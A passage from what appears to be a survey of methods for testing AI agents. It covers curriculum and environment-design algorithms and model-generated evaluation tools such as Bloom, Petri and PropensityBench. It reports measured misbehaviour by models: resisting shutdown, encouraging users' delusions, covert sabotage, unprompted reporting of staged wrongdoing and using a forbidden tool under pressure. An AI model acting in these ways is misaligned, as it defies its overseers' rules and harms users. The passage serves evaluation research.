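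*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) starts from an underspecified environment, a simulator with some settings left open, such as where the walls of a maze go. Filling in all of these settings gives one environment ξ.

They compare three rules for choosing among these environments. Domain randomisation ignores the student and samples at random. A minimax adversary picks the environment where the student's return is lowest, which tends to produce mazes with the goal walled off. Their own rule, which follows a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the environment with the highest regret:

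Regret(π, ξ) = V\*(ξ) − V(π; ξ)

V(π; ξ) is the average return of the student's policy π in environment ξ, and V\*(ξ) is the best average return any policy could get there. Three invented mazes show the difference.

| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, open path | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long path with dead ends | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

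A minimax adversary would choose a maze whose goal is walled off, while a search for high regret would choose a solvable maze with a long path to the goal. Regret is zero wherever even the best policy fails, so the search avoids impossible mazes. Maximin Bayesian regret avoids impossible environments for the same reason.

Training then becomes a game in which the teacher raises regret and the student lowers it:

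min over π of max over ξ of Regret(π, ξ)

Dennis and colleagues proved that the solution to this game succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy does. The proof requires the returns of any two successes, or any two failures, to differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

The standard maze benchmark in this field does not meet that condition. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the allowed steps it used. A success therefore earns between 0.1 and almost 1, and a failure earns 0. Failing a very long maze can add as little as 0.1 to regret, while reaching the goal slowly in a short maze can add almost 0.9. A tester who cares only about failure should score each run as 1 for a success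 or 0 for a failure.

A tester could also use regret to bound how far an agent falls short in deployment, on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose highest regret across Ξ is low does nearly as well as possible on any mix of environments from Ξ. If a finished agent's highest regret were 0.1, its average shortfall in deployment could not exceed 0.1, as long as deployment stayed within Ξ and the reward was correct there. But the highest regret found by a search may be well below the true maximum.

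### PAIRED, prioritised level replay and ACCEL

V\* is usually unknown, so each method has to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which uses a second agent called the antagonist. The teacher builds a maze, and both agents try it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the student learns to reduce it. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail. Once the student can solve simple mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones that the antagonist can still solve.

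Using the antagonist's best run brings the estimate closer to V\*, but it would mislead a tester who wanted to compare the two agents. If both agents pass a maze half the time and each tries it four times, the antagonist's expected best result is 0.94 and the protagonist's expected average is 0.50. The expected score is therefore 0.44, although the agents are equally good. Averaging both agents' runs would avoid this bias.

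The antagonist can also share the student's weaknesses, since both train on the same mazes. Mead and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes where the agent must fetch a key to unlock a door. If neither agent has learned to use keys, both fail and the estimated regret is zero, so the teacher gets no reward for building such mazes. Students trained with PAIRED did extremely poorly when they later had to use a key.

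Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs neither an antagonist nor a learned teacher. It generates random levels, estimates the student's regret in each and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. It then alternates between trying new levels and replaying stored ones. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying level i as

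P(i) = (1 − τ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + τ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1, and a smaller β gives it a larger share of the replays. With three levels and τ = 0, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18% if β is 1, and 89%, 9% and 2% if β is 0.3. The second term, in which c is the current time and Cᵢ is the time of level i's last replay, favours levels that the student has not replayed recently. This keeps the scores up to date as the student improves, so someone testing an agent that has finished training would not need it.

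ACCEL adds mutation to PLR. It makes small random edits to replayed levels, scores the results and stores the best. This works if small edits to a high-regret level usually produce levels that also have high regret. Quality-diversity search also mutates environments, but ACCEL doesn't divide its buffer into cells, so near-copies of one level can fill it.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) extended PLR and ACCEL to choose an agent's instructions as well as its surroundings. A typical task is to go to a ball and then to a red square. Most pairs of independently sampled tasks and mazes are impossible, for example because the task mentions a door that the maze does not have. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while those trained with PLR or ACCEL did far better. One version of ACCEL did well even though it started with one-step tasks in single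 rooms containing one object, so mutation produced all the added complexity.

Some of their edits would also help a tester find where a long task goes wrong. If a run stops partway, the program can set the stage the agent reached as the new goal, or start a new run from that stage with only the remaining steps.

### What the usual estimates need

PLR and ACCEL usually estimate regret with the help of the student's value network, which predicts the return still to come from what the student observes. The basic quantity is the prediction error at step t:

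δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward, V(oₜ) is the prediction from observation oₜ, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The error is positive when a step turns out better than predicted.

Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onwards, with less weight on later ones, replaces negative totals with zero and averages over the run:

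PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ, 0)

T is the length of the run, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. This estimate needs only one run and the value network. But Mead and colleagues point out that the estimate is high when the student does better than its value network predicted, which is odd for a measure of regret. If the network predicts 0.2 and the student earns 1, the score is high, but if the network predicts 0.9 throughout the run and the student earns nothing, the score is about zero.

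Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the student has ever earned in the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

MaxMC needs enough runs for R_max to be close to the best possible return, and it suits only environments where the reward comes at the end. If the student has never solved a level, it cannot distinguish the level from an impossible one.

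Someone testing an agent from outside usually has no value network. The tester can instead subtract the agent's average return from R_max, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in one of their estimates.

### How well the estimates track regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which robots steer around obstacles using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC had success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again in each level and compared the estimates with its success rate, p.

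In a solvable level with a pass/fail result, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as p rises. MaxMC rose slightly instead. PVL was somewhat higher in levels the agent passed only some of the time, but it varied so much that levels the agent had mastered could score just as high. The researchers suspect that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees little of its surroundings. They analyzed only one agent in one simulation, so the estimates may be more accurate in other settings.

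Regret itself worked well when the researchers could calculate it. Students did well when training used only solvable levels and ranked them by failure rate (1 − p). The same ranking did badly when the generator could also produce impossible levels, which then ranked highest.

Since solvability is often hard to check, Rutherford and colleagues proposed ranking levels by learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

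They interpret p as the chance that the student has a success to learn from and 1 − p as its room for improvement. The score is zero for levels that the student always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. By default, their program samples 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training levels from these and half at random. After 50 rounds of training, it samples again. Students trained this way were more robust than those trained with PLR in all four simulations the researchers tried.

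### Testing on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues designed a robustness test that works for any trained agent. They sample 10,000 random solvable levels and run the agent ten times on each. They then select the α% of levels where it did worst, run it on those again, and report its average success rate in the new runs. Financial analysts call this kind of measure conditional value at risk.

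The new runs avoid the problem in quality-diversity archives where some environments score well by luck. Without these runs, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each level would appear to pass its worst 100 levels only about 58% of the time.

In Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, most training methods had similar success rates on hand-designed test levels but differed clearly on the worst-level test. In JaxNav with a single robot, all the methods had similar averages over the full sample but differed on the worst levels. An average can therefore hide differences that matter when failures have serious consequences.

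The test takes 100,000 runs, not counting the repeats, so it is practical only in a fast simulator. It also relies on random sampling, so it will probably miss failures that occur in fewer than one level in 10,000. Each agent has its own worst levels, so two agents with the same score may fail in different situations.

### TRACED and DEGen

Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve estimates of regret. They measure success by how well student agents learn, which is only indirect evidence of how useful the selected environments would be as tests.

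*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second prediction error to PVL. It trains a model to predict what will happen after each action, and treats a level as harder when these predictions are wrong. It also favours levels with high co-learnability, meaning that training on them is followed by a fall in the estimated difficulty of other levels. Co-learnability isn't useful for testing a finished agent, because the agent no longer learns.

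After 10,000 updates, students trained with TRACED solved 66% on 12 unseen mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and PLR reached 65%, so TRACED's main benefit over PLR was faster training. For a two-legged robot on rough ground, the average return after 10,000 updates was 90 with TRACED and 50 with ACCEL. By then, 15% of the terrains in TRACED's buffer combined at least two severe obstacles, while ACCEL's buffer had no such terrains. In JaxNav, TRACED did about as well as training by learnability.

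The prediction error accounted for most of the gain. In a separate comparison on the mazes, the solve rate fell from 70% to 40% without the prediction error, but only to 65% without co-learnability. However, Cho and colleagues note that the prediction error becomes noisy when events are highly random, because even a good model cannot predict them.

Mead and colleagues propose maximised negative advantage (MNA), which is high when a run turns out worse than the agent's own predictions suggested it could. For example, if the predicted return rises to 0.8 halfway through a maze and the agent then runs out of time, MNA treats 0.8 as achievable and measures the gap between it and the actual return of 0 over the whole run. The full score averages such gaps over many starting points and time spans. The score is zero if the agent has never solved the level, since an overoptimistic value network could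 otherwise give impossible levels high scores.

The DEGen teacher builds a level while the student explores it, filling in only the squares the student can see. The teacher can then receive a reward for each part of the level instead of one reward for the whole, which makes it easier to learn which choices made the level hard for the student. The table shows how many hand-designed test levels the students solved on average. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

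| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

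Changing only the score raised PLR's result in the key mazes from 3% to 84%. But no score was best everywhere. In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. The researchers suggest that a score that favours easier levels helps there because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are very hard.

DEGen's advantage was greatest in large mazes. When the training mazes with keys measured 21 by 21 squares, its students solved 80% of the test levels, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, both using MNA. At 17 by 17, DEGen and PLR performed almost equally. Training with DEGen took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL.

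DEGen's environments depend on what the agent does, which is a drawback for testing. An agent that turns left gets a different maze from one that turns right, so a tester would have to save the finished mazes and run every agent in all of them.

### Learnability and information

A level that is good for learning may reveal nothing about the agent. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at some skill, and the tester can choose among three invented levels.

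| Level | Competent agent passes | Incompetent agent passes | Learnability for either agent | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| Requires the skill | 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.71 bits |
| Too hard for both | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0 bits |

The coin toss has the highest possible learnability but provides no information. The level that requires the skill provides 0.71 of a possible 1 bit, yet it has the same learnability as the level that is too hard for both agents.

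The reason is that a result can be uncertain in two ways. If p̄ is the average chance of passing over the hypotheses, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

This gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for the coin toss and 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025 for the level that requires the skill. The first term is learnability, the uncertainty that remains when the tester knows which kind of agent is being tested. Information comes from the second term, the variance of p, which measures how much p differs between hypotheses. The formula p(1 − p) also gives Fisher information in the Rasch model, but only because the chance of passing rises with ability in that model.

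Rutherford and colleagues limit their score to deterministic environments with pass/fail results, which excludes a coin toss. But a deterministic maze can have the same effect if the goal is down one of two identical corridors and the agent has time to try only one. Any agent that picks at random will pass half the time.

True regret is zero for the coin toss, because no policy can pass more than half the time. An estimate based on the best run so far would be about 0.5, because a lucky pass is counted as repeatable. Regret also differs from information gain on the level that is too hard for both agents. If an expert could pass it 95% of the time, each agent would have a regret of 0.90, but the tester could not tell from the result which agent they have.

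### Using these methods to test agents

When regret is measured against a second agent instead of the best possible policy, it measures how well an environment distinguishes the two agents. Given two trained agents, a teacher like PAIRED's could learn to build environments where one does well and the other does badly. Differential stress testing and MADRID already search for similar performance gaps.

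Environments from one agent's training are not a fair test for several agents. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the student and its curriculum as coupled, because the curriculum determines the student's experience and the student's behaviour shapes the next curriculum. Suppose agents A and B each fail 5% of levels, and their failures are unrelated. On levels that A fails, A passes 0% and B passes 95%, and on levels that B fails, the figures are reversed. Combining equal numbers of both gives each agent a pass rate of 47.5%, which correctly ranks them as equal but greatly overstates how often they fail.

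Rutherford and colleagues compare agents more fairly by running them all on the same random sample of levels. They count the levels at each combination of success rates, such as 90% for one agent and 20% for the other. A tester could keep the levels with the largest gaps as tests that distinguish the agents, and use the full sample to estimate how common failure is. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a teacher that discovers a set of evaluation environments and uses them to represent the student's policy. A tester could give the same set to several agents.

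An agent may also have a low success rate because it is pursuing something other than the level's goal. Mitsides and colleagues use a language model to write training levels for Craftax, a survival game, and choose which levels to build on according to their learnability. Without an extra incentive, students pursued easy rewards such as food and materials instead of the level's goal, so the language model had no way to distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the student ignored. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's recent average return in the main game. With the complete method, students earned 17% more reward on average than with the best alternative. When testing a finished agent, which can't be retrained with a bonus, a tester can remove the competing rewards to measure competence or leave them in to see what the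 agent prefers.

*Towards Agent-Based Test Support Systems* (Ogbodo, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses ACCEL to train an agent to position the sensors that engineers attach to a structure to measure how it vibrates. The best positions depend on which frequencies the engineers want to study. ACCEL varies the test set-up while the agent learns to move the sensors. The agent's reward is the increase in a measure based on the sensors' Fisher information about the structure's properties. Once trained, the agent can place sensors for a new set-up without a separate optimisation. Testers of AI systems could similarly train an agent to choose environments and reward it for expected information gain, much as Hartmann and colleagues trained language models to choose questions.

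## Language models as environment generators

Most of the generators described so far fill in a fixed set of parameters, such as the walls of a maze or the position of a camera. A language model can instead write the whole situation, including a company, its emails, the available tools and the person giving the instructions. The environment space Ξ then consists of text and code and has no clear limits. Testers can reach situations that nobody would have thought to include as parameters, but they can no longer sample the space evenly or easily measure how different two environments are.

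A language model can mutate a test environment by rewriting it. For example, a tester can ask the model to keep a conflict of interest but move it from a bank to a hospital, though the rewrite may also change details that the tester wanted to hold constant.

Many systems also use a judge model for scoring, because code can't easily detect some behaviors, such as flattering a user. Code can check the result of a game, as in AutoEnv, or of a programming task, as in Prism.

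A system that generates many environments is searching only if the agent's behavior in one environment affects which one comes next.

### Many scenarios for one behaviour

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that estimates how often a model shows one behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. The researcher supplies a "seed", which here means a configuration file and not a random number. It contains a description of the behaviour, the settings and, if the researcher wishes, some example conversations. Bloom then runs four stages:

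1. **Understanding:** a model reads the description and examples, and explains what the behaviour looks like and why it matters.
2. **Ideation:** a model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the tools and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the tested model receives.
3. **Rollout:** a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, adapting to the replies to try to bring out the behaviour. It stops when it succeeds or runs out of turns.
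4. **Judgment:** a judge model scores each record from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7.

Bloom searches within each conversation but not across scenarios. It writes all the scenarios before it tests the model, so it does not write more scenarios like the ones that prove revealing. This suits measuring how often a behaviour occurs, because selecting scenarios by their results would inflate the rate. But the rate may still be much higher than in ordinary use, because another model is trying to provoke the behaviour.

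To test whether Bloom can tell models apart, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models system prompts describing ten unusual traits, such as defending inanimate objects. They hid these prompts from the judge and compared each altered model with the ordinary one over 50 rollouts of each, repeated three times. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten traits. The elicitation rate for defending objects was about 70% in the altered model and near zero in the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

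This was a fairly easy test, because Bloom looked for the behavior using the same description that the altered model had been given to follow. A trait that a model learned in training and shows only in some situations would probably be harder to detect.

The researchers also measured four behaviours in 16 models available in late 2025, with 100 rollouts per behaviour and three repetitions. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 encouraged users' delusions in 0% of rollouts and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 88%. On self-preservation, Opus 4.5 scored 10%, the older Opus 4.1 scored 85% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 7%. DeepSeek V3 scored between 70% and 91% across the four behaviours.

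A model's score on the sabotage test depends on both its ability to sabotage and its willingness to do so. The system prompt includes an instruction to carry out a harmful side task in secret, so Opus 4.5's score of 0% could mean that it refused or that it tried and failed.

Rankings can depend on Bloom's settings. The researchers ranked four Claude models by how much each model favoured its own work, then repeated the test with different settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three models changed.

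### Exploring a conversation by going back

Anthropic's other tool, Petri, tests for many behaviours at once. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a scenario, and a model called the auditor acts it out with the tested model. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. The auditor plays the user and tries to get the tested model to help with the plan.

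After each reply from the tested model, the auditor can continue or return to an earlier point and try something else. For example, if the tested model urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor's context keeps the abandoned branch. At the end, a judge scores the whole record, including the abandoned branches.

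This is a search through a tree of possible conversations, but the auditor chooses branches by its own judgment instead of a rule like UCT. The auditor can mistake luck for the effect of a new approach. If a model helps with the plan 30% of the time however the user phrases the request, an auditor that makes six attempts will get help at least once 88% of the time. Petri's results therefore show that a behaviour can occur, but not how common it is. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to find behaviours and Bloom to measure them.

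People do most of the searching across scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises researchers to try draft seeds on a few models, drop those unlikely to be informative, and revise the rest after reading the conversations.

The first version of Petri, from October 2025, came with 111 seeds, and the second had 181. Anthropic released Petri 3.0 in May 2026, when it transferred the tool to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This version separates the auditor from the tested model so that users can adapt each one. It also incorporates Bloom and has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, which combines the two tools, a model writes the scenarios and scoring criteria from a description of the behaviour being tested, and Petri's auditor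 runs the scenarios.

Petri can also help compare hypotheses. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine work and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report it without being asked. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently had the largest effect for most models. It lowered GPT-5's average score for unprompted reporting from about 0.25 to below 0.05.

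In another version, the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, but models sometimes still tried to report it. A model that reports to prevent harm should ignore the sugar, but one following the plot of a whistleblowing story might report it anyway. The harmless version therefore distinguishes between these two explanations, unlike the original.

### Inventing tasks and keeping the new ones

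Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. Their program keeps an archive of tasks and repeats these steps:

1. It shows the scientist some earlier tasks and how the subject did on them.
2. The scientist writes a task family, a short program containing two related tasks, their instructions and a scoring rule. The rule can check the answer with code or call a judge model.
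3. The subject tries the draft. The scientist sees the result and can revise the task up to five times, for example to correct a mistake or change the difficulty.
4. GPT-4o compares the finished task with the five most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it unless GPT-4o considers it "interestingly new."
5. The subject makes five attempts, and the program counts the task as solved if at least 60% succeed.

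This is a search because the subject's results influence later tasks, but the filter selects for novelty rather than failure, difficulty or discrimination. Researchers have also begun to evolve whole environments in a similarly open-ended way to find unsafe behaviour in agents.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each task kept. Human raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. According to the automatic scores, GPT-4o solved every task about legal texts but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. It also made some elementary mistakes, such as answering 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4.

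Lu and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Llama 3 8B. It did much worse than GPT-4o on multi-step reasoning, but the gap was smaller in creative writing. As with other searches aimed at one agent, the comparison is not neutral, because the scientist had adjusted the tasks to GPT-4o.

### Keeping the facts in code

When a model makes up the results of tool calls, as in Bloom and Petri, it can contradict itself. A file that the agent deleted may reappear ten turns later, and two runs of the same scenario may differ in ways that affect the outcome. *AutoControl Arena* (2026) keeps the environment's state in executable code, while a language model supplies the narrative. The tester can then inspect the final state directly and does not need a judge to work out what happened. However, the agent can change only what the code represents.

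### An allowed tool and a forbidden one

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure an agent's inclination to do something dangerous separately from its ability to do it. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools that are supposed to complete it equally well. The instructions forbid one tool by name and explain the harm it would cause. Calling a tool takes little skill, so the agent's choice should mostly reflect its inclination.

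Only the forbidden tool works. The allowed tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. The test therefore shows whether an agent would rather fail than break the rule, but not which tool it would prefer if both worked.

The agent first has up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives 12 messages that increase the pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer, and has up to 12 turns after each. The score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point. Combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests. The forbidden tool has a harmful-sounding name in one version and a harmless-sounding name in another, but its function and the warning are the same in both.

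| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 46% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 79% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 58% | 75% | 80% |

When the tool had a harmless name, o4-mini used it almost four times as often. The model was apparently reacting in large part to the wording, since a model that avoids the tool because of the harm it would cause should avoid it under either name.

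The effect of pressure is less certain, because agents under pressure also have more opportunities to break the rule. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each of the 13 stages, it would reach 47% without any effect from pressure, and it scored 46%. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 78%. Repetition probably accounts for less than these estimates, since some scenarios are more tempting than others. Some models also made more than 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message. Sending 12 neutral reminders instead of the pressure messages would show how much of the increase comes from pressure.

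The design does not completely remove the influence of ability, either. The agent must gather information before it can use the allowed tool, while the forbidden tool needs no input. A weak agent may therefore use the forbidden tool because it is easier, which could partly explain Qwen 3 8B's high score without pressure. However, across the 12 models tested, scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with a general measure of ability.

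PropensityBench used language models to write its scenarios in advance, rather than searching for them using the tested agent's results. A program checked that the agent could obtain all the information the allowed tool requires, and human reviewers removed incoherent scenarios.

### Low diversity and blind spots

Language models tend to return to the same ideas. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist in Lu and colleagues' program, 2,873 of its tasks passed the novelty filter and fell into 46 groups. Nine of those groups, containing 633 tasks (22%), have "quantum" in their names, such as quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. None of the groups from GPT-4o's own run does. The filter compares a task only with its closest neighbours, so it can accept hundreds of variations on one theme as long as each differs a little from the others.

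Three shorter runs with GPT-4o covered roughly the same subjects. Lu and colleagues regard this as a sign of stability, but it also means that subjects missing from one run are likely to be missing from the next.

Gupta and colleagues found similar biases when they had four models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Letting the generator search the web made its questions mostly neutral and about policy. No version produced many questions about culture, so combining the four models would not have filled that gap.

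A generator can also write a good scenario but act it out badly. The researchers had four models play the user in the same scenarios for a trait called "increasing pep," in which a model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. With GPT-5 as the user, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by only about 1 point on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points with the other three.

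Low diversity among scenarios makes a result less precise than it would be with the same number of independent scenarios. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten original ones and four variations on each. If the tested model behaves the same way in every variation, the set provides only ten independent results. For an elicitation rate of 50%, the standard error would then be 16 percentage points instead of 7.

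Using several generators helps, and Lu and colleagues recommend it. The tester could also sort scenarios into an archive by features such as topic and type of user, as in quality-diversity search, and ask the generators for new ones to fill the empty cells.

### Errors by the judge model

Judge models vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 records by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting those models' mistakes. Because the sample was only 40 records, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92.

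Claude judges almost always gave the same record the same score when they reread it, while GPT-5's scores often changed. Averaging the scores from several readings reduces this noise but cannot correct an error that a judge repeats every time.

In Lu and colleagues' study, the automatic scores had an F1 of 0.86 against human judgments. F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that are detected. If F1 was calculated in the usual way, 0.86 means about one disagreement for every three successes on which the automatic scores and human judgments agree, so the error rate could be as high as 25%.

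The automatic scoring was too generous more often than too strict, especially on hard tasks. As tasks became harder, the success rate judged by people fell steeply, but the automatic success rate barely changed. Automatic scores alone could therefore make it difficult to tell when tasks become too hard for the subject.

Some of the published examples also have faults. One task told GPT-4o to reverse the words in a sentence, capitalise each one and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o left "Dog" unchanged, which the researchers present as a failure to follow instructions. But after the second step the sentence contains "Dog" and not "dog", so on a strict reading the answer is correct. In an example presented as a success, GPT-4o describes an object from drawings of its sides. If the drawings are read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object could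 match both.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when a behaviour is rare. If a model shows the behaviour in 1% of rollouts and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about two-thirds of the flagged records will be false alarms, so someone has to read them.

Some safeguards are simple. Petri's judge also scores the quality of the audit, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends checking those scores first and discarding conversations in which the auditor failed. It also advises comparing models instead of relying on absolute scores. Anthropic used judges from three developers for the Petri 2.0 results, so that no single judge's biases determined the ranking.

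### Choosing scenarios by expected information gain

A tester could have a language model write many scenarios and then run the agent only in those with the highest expected information gain (EIG). This requires a simulated agent for each hypothesis. One way to make these agents is to give a model different system prompts, as Gupta and colleagues did. The tester would calculate the EIG from how often the judge reports the behaviour in each simulated agent's rollouts.

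Bloom's validation results show how much the EIG can vary. For defending objects, with rates of about 0% and 70%, one rollout provides about 0.49 bits about whether the model has the trait, if both answers are equally likely beforehand. For self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored about 65% and the altered one about 57%, a rollout provides less than 0.01 bits. These rates are averages over whole sets of scenarios, and a tester would calculate the EIG for each scenario separately.

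The judge's errors lower the expected information gain. If one hypothesis predicts the behaviour in 80% of rollouts and another predicts it in 20%, a perfect judge gives 0.28 bits per rollout, while a judge that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction gives 0.17 bits.

Running the simulated agents takes most of the compute. With 100 scenarios, two hypotheses and ten runs of each combination, the tester needs 2,000 runs before testing the real agent, plus reruns of the best scenarios to rule out those that scored well by chance. Another problem is that a model told to act as if it had a trait may not behave like one that acquired the trait in training.

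Bloom, Petri, Automated Capability Discovery and PropensityBench do not select scenarios by expected information gain (EIG). The nearest examples are the programs by Choudhury and colleagues and by Hartmann and colleagues, which use EIG to choose questions in 20 Questions or learn to write them. Each hypothesis in that game is a possible answer, and the reply it implies to a question is usually obvious, whereas hypotheses about an agent's disposition rarely make such clear predictions.

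## Coverage and cost compared

Coverage can mean at least four things, and a set of tests can have plenty of one kind and almost none of another. Parameter coverage is the share of possible settings, such as pit widths, that the tests have tried. Behaviour coverage is the share of the agent's possible behaviours that the tests have brought out, and many quality-diversity archives use this measure. Failure coverage is the number of distinct kinds of failure the tests have found. Hypothesis coverage is the share of pairs of rival hypotheses that at least one test clearly separates.

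Suppose a tester thinks the coin-game agent may seek the coin, go right or head for the end wall. A thousand levels with the coin in random places cover two of the three pairs of hypotheses, because they separate "seeks the coin" from the other two but cannot separate "goes right" from "heads for the wall". Another thousand such levels would not cover the third pair, but one level with the wall moved could. The comparisons below mostly counted failures, and none measured hypothesis coverage.

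### Cluster coverage and entropy

To count kinds of failure, researchers usually run a clustering algorithm that groups similar failures together. Cluster coverage is the share of the k clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread:

entropy = −Σ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ / log₂ k

Here ηᵢ is the share of the method's failures that fall in cluster i. The result is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across the clusters. Two hypothetical methods show how the measures can give conflicting results.

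| | Failures in each of four clusters | Total | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Method B | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | 75% | 0.79 |

Method A is better for a developer who needs one example of every kind of failure, but its low entropy shows that most of its successful runs repeated kinds of failure it had already found.

In the taxi task that Mazouni and colleagues used, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random testing, but the final states of its failures were up to 50% further apart. Coverage rankings can change with the number of clusters, k. *DreamTest* reports coverage for every k from 2 to 40, and in its driving task several rival methods led when k was small but fell behind when k was large.

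### INDAGO

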